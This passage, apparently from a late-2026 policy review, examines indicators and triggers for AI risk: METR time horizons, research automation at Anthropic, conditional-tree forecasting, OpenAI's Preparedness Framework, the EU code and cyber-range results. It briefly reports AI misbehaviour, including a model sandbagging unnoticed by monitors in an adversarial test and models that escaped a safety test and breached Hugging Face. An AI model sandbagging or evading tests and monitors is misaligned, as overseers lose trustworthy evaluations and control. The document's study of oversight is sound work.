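The method's inventors acknowledge two other weaknesses. The method assumes that some time passes between a canary and the development it signals, which may not be true. A good map of the route to powerful AI could also help people build it sooner.

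Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one, so they suggest a low threshold for choosing them. A low threshold makes sense when a canary only leads to more monitoring or a public debate, which is one of the main uses they have in mind. It is harder to defend if a canary automatically triggers an expensive or disruptive response.

### RAND's indicators

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, deal with that problem more directly. They wrote the review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models produced most of the draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. One chapter discusses how little anyone has validated forecasts of AI, and the next recommends indicators that bear on the main disagreements between experts:

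| Area | What to monitor | Disagreement it could help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Results on tests that reward generalising over memorising | Whether current methods are enough for general intelligence |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely automates; AI's contribution to new research directions | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
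| Economic use | Productivity; adoption beyond early trials | How quickly new abilities change the economy |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training; whether more computing power still improves models | Whether current methods reach diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results on tests relevant to national security | Whether theoretical knowledge is becoming practical ability |

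Connecting an indicator to a disagreement explains why the indicator matters, but policymakers also need to know how to respond to it. Sarma and colleagues therefore match different kinds of policy to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what models can do in tests before release, because a model that helps design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects such as job losses, provided the government has already built the systems to deliver it. Support for research needs no trigger because it should continue whatever the forecasts are.

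The chapter describes each area as of early 2026, and parts of it soon became outdated. It describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, although nobody was defending it. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is rapid.

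They also propose two concrete triggers: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either occurred, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

But they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning once models reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The proposed triggers are compatible with this warning because they only start a reassessment.

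### Has AI reached the multi-week trigger?

METR's time horizons seem the obvious measure for software projects. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the trigger is a time horizon of 80 hours.

The 12-hour figure that the British scenarios cite for February 2026 is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and few of them were very long. Also, only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

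Going from 12 hours to 80 takes about 2.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pace reported by Newsroom America, a model would reach 80 hours around January 2027. At the seven-month pace that METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would do so around September 2027. If the true figure in February 2026 was 66 hours, the trigger was a month or two away.

These dates also assume that one doubling is about as hard as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

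METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Results in everyday work may be less impressive. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that AI completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. On the other hand, a single developer might have needed several weeks to build the chat app that Claude built in 2025, so on a generous reading, AI had reached the trigger before RAND proposed it.

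As of December 2026, AI has most likely reached, or nearly reached, the trigger for well-specified projects that a computer can check, but probably not for projects in which someone must judge what is worth building. RAND's wording covers both kinds of project. A usable version would specify the kind of project, the success rate and the number of trials. For example, a model might have to complete at least 10 of 20 new projects that each took professionals 80 hours or more, including some that only people can judge.

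### Has AI automated half of AI research?

The best evidence on research automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

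The pace of research would double if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. It would also double if AI helped people do every task twice as fast without automating any of them. A doubled pace therefore does not show that AI has automated half of the research. METR found that humans were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, which is closer to the second case.

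The answer also depends on what people count. The share of code that AI writes could be far higher than the share of research directions it chooses. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet the company's overall progress only roughly doubled. Either the staff overestimated the effect or other parts of the work slowed progress, and probably both. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers track measures including the number and length of experiments run by AI agents, the agents' error rates and the kinds of problems people delegate to them.

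So the public evidence doesn't show whether AI has reached this trigger, even at Anthropic, the only company METR's assessment covers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

This exposes a weakness in the 2021 monitoring proposal. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to study AI products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal work. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when models that Anthropic had not released were added. A government that wants to use this trigger needs access to that kind of data, or an evaluator who has it.

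### Binding triggers or structured review

Anthropic has its own threshold for research automation, and the dispute over it shows what can happen when a trigger carries obligations. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research. Rodriguez says that by the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development.

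In August 2026, Anthropic said its models had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

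This supports RAND's warning that people will dispute thresholds when the time comes. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves it unclear whether progress has doubled. A company required to act once its best estimate reaches 2 would not have to act yet, but a company required to act unless it can rule out a doubling would. Anyone setting a binding trigger has to choose between such rules in advance, because the choice can matter more than the threshold.

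A structured review is preferable for other reasons too. A developer can train its models to do well or badly on a test that has consequences. Progress may also take a route that the trigger doesn't cover, as it did with the bots in the voter example. And an automatic response could do harm if the measurement is wrong, for instance by delaying a model that would have helped defend computer networks.

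Still, RAND's historical argument is weaker than it looks. Policy did not change when AI passed professional exams, but RAND mentions no government that had promised to act when that happened. Those cases show that people get used to achievements when no one has committed to a response, which is also a reason to commit to one. Early commitments are valuable because the people deciding later may have reasons to wait. A company about to sell shares, for example, has a financial interest in concluding that it has not crossed a threshold that would require expensive precautions.

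Binding commitments also let outsiders check a company's conclusions. METR and Cotra could challenge Anthropic's conclusion because the company had written down its criteria. They would have found this much harder if Anthropic had only promised to keep the situation under review.

The review and some cheap precautions should probably be automatic, with costly or irreversible steps left to judgement. For example, if the estimated range for research progress included a doubling, a developer might have to give independent evaluators its data within two weeks and restrict access to its most capable internal model until they reported. The evaluators would have a deadline, and the restrictions would stay in place if they could not agree. Whether to stop training the next model would remain a separate decision, because nobody has yet found a measurement good enough to make it automatic.

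## Choosing indicators by how much they would change a forecast

An arrow in a canaries graph shows that one advance would help another, but not how much the first should raise concern about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify such links for the most extreme risk, human extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the earlier events that would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which they defined as world population falling below 5,000.

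### From an interview to a tree

The team interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or on threats to humanity's survival, and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate, supposing it had happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

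The result is a conditional tree. Each event has one branch where it happens and one where it doesn't, and every path ends in a revised probability of extinction.

Most of the ideas were too vague for anyone to check. One expert imagined AI causing many people to lose control over their own lives in some area of administration. The institute's staff turned this into a question with five alternative conditions. One was that by 2030, AI systems would have denied at least 1% of a country's population access to some or all of their money for a year.

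The interviews produced 75 questions, though staff never finished wording some of them. To shorten the list, the team used quick judgements from eight superforecasters, who spent about a minute on each question, and from five of the researchers' colleagues, who stood in for the experts. Superforecasters then fully rated 13 of the questions and were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts also rated random selections from a similar list, so only four to six experts answered any one question.

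### Scoring an indicator

For each question, raters estimated the chance that the event would occur and the risk of extinction if it did. The risk if it did not occur can be calculated from these figures and the rater's starting estimate of extinction risk, which must equal the average of the two risks, weighted by the chance of each outcome.

Suppose that the risk of some AI catastrophe starts at 10%, and that a government can monitor one of two indicators.

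| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event occurs | 50% | 20% |
| Risk if it occurs | 11% | 30% |
| Risk if it does not occur | 9% | 5% |
| Expected shift | 1 percentage point | 8 percentage points |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.17% | 13.6% |

Indicator A is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by one point. Indicator B has a 20% chance of raising it by 20 points and an 80% chance of lowering it by 5, so the average size of the shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. A rater who said that B would raise the risk to 60% would contradict the starting estimate, because 20% of 60% is 12%, which is already above that estimate. Participants in the study often made this kind of mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to revise their answers.

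McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by their value of information, which here means how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty in a way equivalent to using entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the risk p is 0% or 100%, and highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%. At 10% it is 0.469 bits. Knowing the answer to A leaves 0.468 bits on average, and knowing the answer to B leaves 0.405. Dividing the reduction in entropy by the starting entropy gives the percentages in the last row of the table, which let us compare a rater who starts at 17% with one who starts at 0.1%. By this measure B is about 80 times as informative as A, although its expected shift is only eight times as large, because entropy gives small shifts very little weight.

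A decision-maker also needs to know how high the risk must be to justify acting. If the threshold is 20%, only B can change the decision, since A leaves the risk at 9% or 11%. A 20% threshold would make sense if, for example, acting cost £200 million and prevented a loss of £1 billion. Without any indicator, the government would not act, and its expected loss would be £100 million. With B, it would spend £200 million one time in five and otherwise accept a 5% risk, which has an expected loss of £50 million. Its expected cost would then be £80 million, so B is worth up to £20 million and A is worth nothing.

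This is the older meaning of the term. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) describes it as the difference in value from changing decisions once some uncertainties are known. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using the information. The two meanings coincide if the only loss is a particular penalty for inaccurate forecasts, but a government also faces other losses.

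They can even produce different rankings. If the threshold for action were 35%, B would be worthless too. A third event that has a 2% chance of occurring but would raise the risk to 60% could then be the only useful indicator of the three, although its expected shift is just 2 points. The institute's scores can therefore help find candidate indicators, which the decision-maker should check against the actual threshold.

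### The best questions

The superforecasters began with an average extinction risk of 0.25% and the experts with 16.8%. This is how much of their uncertainty some of the highest-scoring questions would remove:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
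| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts agree that pathogens able to threaten human extinction are possible, and many expect them to be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
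| Spending on AI is very high, aligning it with human goals looks difficult, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Most of these numbers are small. The best question for 2030 would remove less than 4% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and just over 1% of the experts'. On average, the experts would learn about nine times as much from the questions for 2050 and 2070 as from those for 2030, but a government that has to decide in the next few years cannot wait for those answers.

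The ranking is also fragile. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, and the top scores depend on individual respondents. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of services in this way, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This implies that half of their estimated extinction risk came from futures in which that event happened before 2030. Without this person's answers, the question's average score would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

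The two groups disagreed most about the last question in the table. The experts found it the most informative, but it slightly lowered the superforecasters' average estimate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned general AI by 2070 as a sign that there would be no general AI at all. Anyone commissioning such an exercise therefore needs to decide whose forecasts the indicators should change.

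### Comparison with forecasting platforms

The superforecasters also rated ten AI questions that the team had picked, mainly for their popularity, from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make forecasts. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The question of whether AI would be able to generate a high-quality film on request in 2028 had the most participants (1,023) and scored 0.00%.

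The comparison is biased towards the interviews, because most of the 13 questions were chosen for having done well in the first round, which partly used the same superforecasters, while nobody had selected the platform questions for informativeness. As a check, the team had included two questions drawn at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half, and both scored lower than the best two platform questions. So the result is evidence for interviewing and filtering together. Without the unusual superforecaster's answer, the ratio would be roughly six instead of nine.

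The difference in subject matter may be a more useful finding. AI's abilities and investment made up 48% of the categories assigned to the platform questions and 36% of those assigned to the interview questions, while concrete harms made up 7% and 20%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments which mainly track capabilities and investment may be overvaluing them, at least as signs of extinction risk. But a sample of eleven experts is weak evidence for this, and one of the superforecasters' best questions was about revenue.

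### No question has reached its date

As of early December 2026, none of the interview questions or the ten platform questions has passed its date, so there is no record of how they resolved. The earliest is due at the end of 2026. It resolves positively if at least two of three things have happened:

- respectable journals have published at least three review articles generated solely by AI;
- at least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use;
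- more than 70% of the authors of leading mechanical engineering papers say in a survey that they could not do their current research without AI.

Even this question may be hard to settle. People could argue about whether an app is "solely" the work of AI if a person told the AI what to build, and someone would have to run the survey. The question also wasn't among the 13 with a full rating, so we would learn little from its answer about whether the scores were right.

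Some questions can resolve before their dates. The question about power-seeking AI includes hacking that an AI system does on its own initiative. OpenAI's models arguably did this when they escaped a safety test and breached Hugging Face. But the question also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system, and it is unclear whether stopping a test would meet that condition.

The institute put some of the questions online so that more people could forecast them, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects ten. Few people took part early on. By October 2024, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had 12 forecasters, who put the chance at 70%, compared with averages in the study of 38% for superforecasters and 54% for experts. In December 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34%, close to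 the experts' 37% and about twice the superforecasters' 16%, but hardly anyone had traded on it.

### Stated updates and real ones

All the scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. The superforecasters had rated most of the questions about two months earlier, in the one-minute round, which gives some direct evidence of how stable these answers are. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their earlier and later scores was 0.03, so the earlier score was almost useless for predicting the later one. They all rated the question about revenue as worthless in the one-minute round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the later round.

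The scores may have differed because the first answers were snap judgements and the wording of some questions had changed. Scores were more consistent on the later questions, where five of the eight superforecasters gave very similar scores both times. McCaslin and colleagues propose a stronger test. Once the 2030 answers are known, participants would give new estimates of extinction risk, which could be compared with what they had said they would think. Until then, a monitoring body using this method could have its experts repeat their ratings after a few weeks, with the same wording, and distrust any indicator whose score changes a lot.

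Another approach is to measure how much beliefs move. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used 293 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of probability. For each question, eight language models each proposed a smaller question that would be answered within a particular 30-day period. The models saw only news from before that period. The score depended on how far the original question's market price moved between the day before the smaller question's answer became known and the day after.

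The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the largest movement in each period, which could be identified only in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. This matters because McCaslin and colleagues hoped that language models could take over some of the work of interviewing people and writing questions for conditional trees. Newer models may do better.

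Market movements are better evidence than stated updates, but a price can change because of unrelated news on the same day, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The approach also works only for questions that settle fairly soon. This rules out questions such as human extinction, because a market could never pay the people who bet on it. A government could still use market data to find out which experts or models are good at choosing indicators for short-term questions. It could then give more weight to their suggestions for long-term questions, though nobody has shown that this skill carries over.

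Even when forecasters report a stable update honestly, it can be hard to interpret. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its results, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of services than if it did not. Such an event might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that this kind of harm might not provoke much of a reaction. In another of its studies, a similar group of worried participants said that warnings involving many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates. An indicator that combines danger and response is therefore a poor guide to action. The superforecasters' top question avoids this ambiguity because it specifies that the response fails.

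### Events with clear answers

The method needs questions that someone can settle, which favours sudden, countable events over gradual change. For this reason, the staff left some questions on the list of 75 unfinished. One came from an interviewee who worried about a world at the mercy of authoritarian states or a few powerful corporations, and another from an interviewee who worried about declining friendships and trust in institutions. Concentration of power was also the clearest gap in the OECD's incident data, so a government that relied on both sources could still miss it.

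As a partial solution, McCaslin and colleagues let panels of experts settle questions that no statistic could. This allows more indicators, but it makes the answers depend on who sits on the panel many years from now. Clear answers also matter because if people can still argue about whether an event happened, they will probably argue about whether to act on it.

An indicator's exact wording matters as much as its subject. Dai and colleagues describe a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market a lot, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the news into account, and the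 second question scored 0.002 bits. Similarly, a court ruling that AI caused some harm may be a reliable indicator but come too late to be useful to a regulator.

### Risks outside the tree

A tree contains only what the interviewees thought of. The institute found its experts through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The interviewers also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more probable ones.

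The choice of final outcome narrows the tree further. A question about falling charitable donations, rising corruption and the spread of autocracy ranked near the bottom in both groups. This means only that the raters did not see these trends as signs of extinction. A justice ministry might have good reasons to monitor corruption, but it would need a tree that ends in an outcome it is responsible for.

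The method can at least show that the chosen questions miss some of the risk. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of outcomes on four leading questions. Their estimate would rise to about 10.7 times its previous level if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did, so they saw a good deal of risk even in futures without any of the four warnings. Two of the seven had also roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the main survey, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. None of the four questions had reached its date, so the change must have come from other news or from thinking the scenarios through.

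Neither clue identifies the missing risks. To find them, a government still needs open-ended scanning and incident reports, and it can add the risks they reveal to the tree as new questions. Each time the experts revise an estimate, the government could also ask them whether the reason was already in the tree. If it usually wasn't, the government is monitoring the wrong events.

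## Written criteria for which risks are tracked: OpenAI's framework and the EU code

Two documents oblige AI developers to measure risks, which a high score on a conditional tree does not do by itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests its new models for every dangerous ability that meets five written criteria. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models should identify risks and keep monitoring them after release.

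OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2, which was still in use in autumn 2026. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In September 2026 the company judged a new model by the cybersecurity thresholds in version 2.

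### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
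- Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with so little skill.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

A risk has to meet all five criteria to be tracked, whereas a severe risk could come first in the Delphi ranking even if nobody knew how to measure it.

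Three risk categories currently meet OpenAI's criteria. Each has a High threshold for models that make existing dangers much worse and a Critical threshold for models that create unprecedented dangers.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a threat without human help |
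| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running |

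Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that might reach a threshold, with indicative scores set in advance. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can order a closer investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The group then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. The scores therefore trigger a review, though some consequences are fixed. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

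### One risk that passes and one that fails

The following table applies the criteria to a large cyberattack and to emotional dependence on chatbots. The judgements are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | Large cyberattack | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: attackers use a model to shut down hospitals or power stations | Yes: lonely users withdraw from other people and their health suffers |
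| Measurable | Yes: testers can give the model a simulated network to attack | Doubtful: a test can show how a chatbot answers a lonely person, but not what months of use do to them |
| Severe | Yes | Possibly, if enough people use chatbots this way |
| Net new | Yes, if the model lets an amateur do what once took a skilled team | Partly: chatbot companions existed in 2021 but were less convincing |
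| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: a hospital can lose its systems within hours | Mostly not: dependence grows slowly, and developers, doctors and families can do something about it |

Emotional dependence could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a billion people used a chatbot and one in 100,000 suffered grave injury as a result, that would be 10,000 people, which is enough. But the risk would still fail the last criterion, even if somebody invented a perfect test for it.

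Gradual job loss fails for much the same reason. It could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it isn't sudden, and governments can respond with retraining and benefits. Statistical offices are good at measuring employment, but their data would not satisfy the second criterion either, because OpenAI asks for tests of what a model can do, not data on what has happened to people who use it or compete with it.

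A slow harm can meet the last criterion if it is irreversible, which leaves some room for argument. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it considers a rapid acceleration in AI progress potentially irremediable. Someone could make a similar argument about the loss of a profession's skills, if the profession has relied on AI for so long that nobody is left to teach them. They would still need a test that predicts this loss from a model's abilities.

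### The research list

OpenAI keeps five other capabilities in what it calls research categories. It studies them, but they don't have High and Critical thresholds of their own:

- carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use;
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources on its own;
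- undermining the safeguards placed on it;
- helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat.

Some of these risks need better tests or a clearer account of how they would cause harm. Others do no direct damage but could make the safeguards against tracked risks useless. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in evaluations, could also invalidate the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could sandbag without the monitors noticing when pushed to evade monitoring in an adversarial test. This was not normal behaviour, but a framework that relies on test scores depends on models not sandbagging.

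The nuclear category shows that severity alone is not enough for a risk to be tracked. A nuclear attack would clearly be severe enough, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to its research list. It explained that the expertise needed to build a weapon is classified and that a company can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting. That is a reason for a government to measure the risk, and OpenAI plans to consult American security officials.

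### How the EU code finds risks

The code starts from the definition of systemic risk in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products and services built on those models.

Developers who sign the code look for these risks in two ways. First, they compile their own list under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples, including public mental health, economic security, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. The developer analyses each candidate and keeps those that meet the definition. Speed and irreversibility count towards including a risk, but neither is required, so a slow harm can qualify more easily than under OpenAI's framework.

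Second, every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever the results of its own analysis. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The developer then writes scenarios showing how each risk might lead to harm. For cyber offence, one could describe a criminal gang that uses a model to find a flaw in software shared by several water companies, then shuts them all down on the same day. Analysts would break this into steps, such as finding the flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection, and evaluators would test the model on each. The results help the developer estimate how probable and severe the harm is, either as a number or as a rating such as "moderate". These scenarios have a narrower purpose than the British government's,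 because each describes one path to one harm to help evaluators decide what to test.

Samwald and colleagues say only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail should be "appropriate". A developer could comply by using a few convenient scenarios, though it must describe its risk modelling to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

The code also includes most of the foresight methods discussed so far. Developers must gather information that doesn't depend on any particular model, and the code suggests doing so through expert panels, incident databases, forecasts of general trends and public consultations, among other methods. They must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability similar to OpenAI's thresholds, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For each risk with such tiers, the developer estimates when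 it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. If the AI Office kept these forecasts and compared them with events, it could learn which developers had judged their own progress realistically.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't show how millions of people will use a model, so signatories collect information for as long as it is on the market. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

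This monitoring has a stated purpose, which the OECD's incident monitor and the proposed nuclear observatory mostly lack. The developer must check whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether its report to the AI Office needs updating. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer may have to restrict the model, add safeguards or withdraw it.

Emotional dependence shows how the process could work for a harm that OpenAI's criteria exclude. Public mental health is among the EU code's examples, so a developer should consider it. The developer might reasonably drop the risk, arguing that much simpler models can also make people dependent, so it isn't specific to advanced capabilities. If it kept the risk, it could write a scenario about teenagers who gradually replace their friends with a chatbot, then survey users and count how many spend several hours a day in personal conversations.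 It wouldn't need a capability test with a pass mark, because Samwald and colleagues allow other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four mandatory risks.

### Legal status of the code

The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are law. In a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs describe its safety chapter as one way to comply with the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk. Developers can choose another way, and adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, but newer models do not get that extra time.

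OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the code. The company therefore has two lists of risks. It can change its own list at any time, but it cannot remove the four risks on the European one.

### Cybersecurity, from early tracking to Critical

OpenAI began tracking cybersecurity in 2023, when its models were far from able to attack a well-defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that success in capture-the-flag challenges, a standard type of hacking exercise, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

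In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on AISI's small, weakly defended test network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating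 system from an ordinary user's account.

These were OpenAI's own assessments, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, was an important outside check. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. It took five months to build and, unlike the earlier network, had no planted way in. The models were told to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research department and were given no further guidance.

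| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI concluded the findings supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The relevant part of the threshold covers inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal. The findings fit two of these three elements well. The models had only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

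"Hardened" is more debatable. Besides the lack of defenders and the setup error, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. AISI turned off one of the Windows features that protect credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

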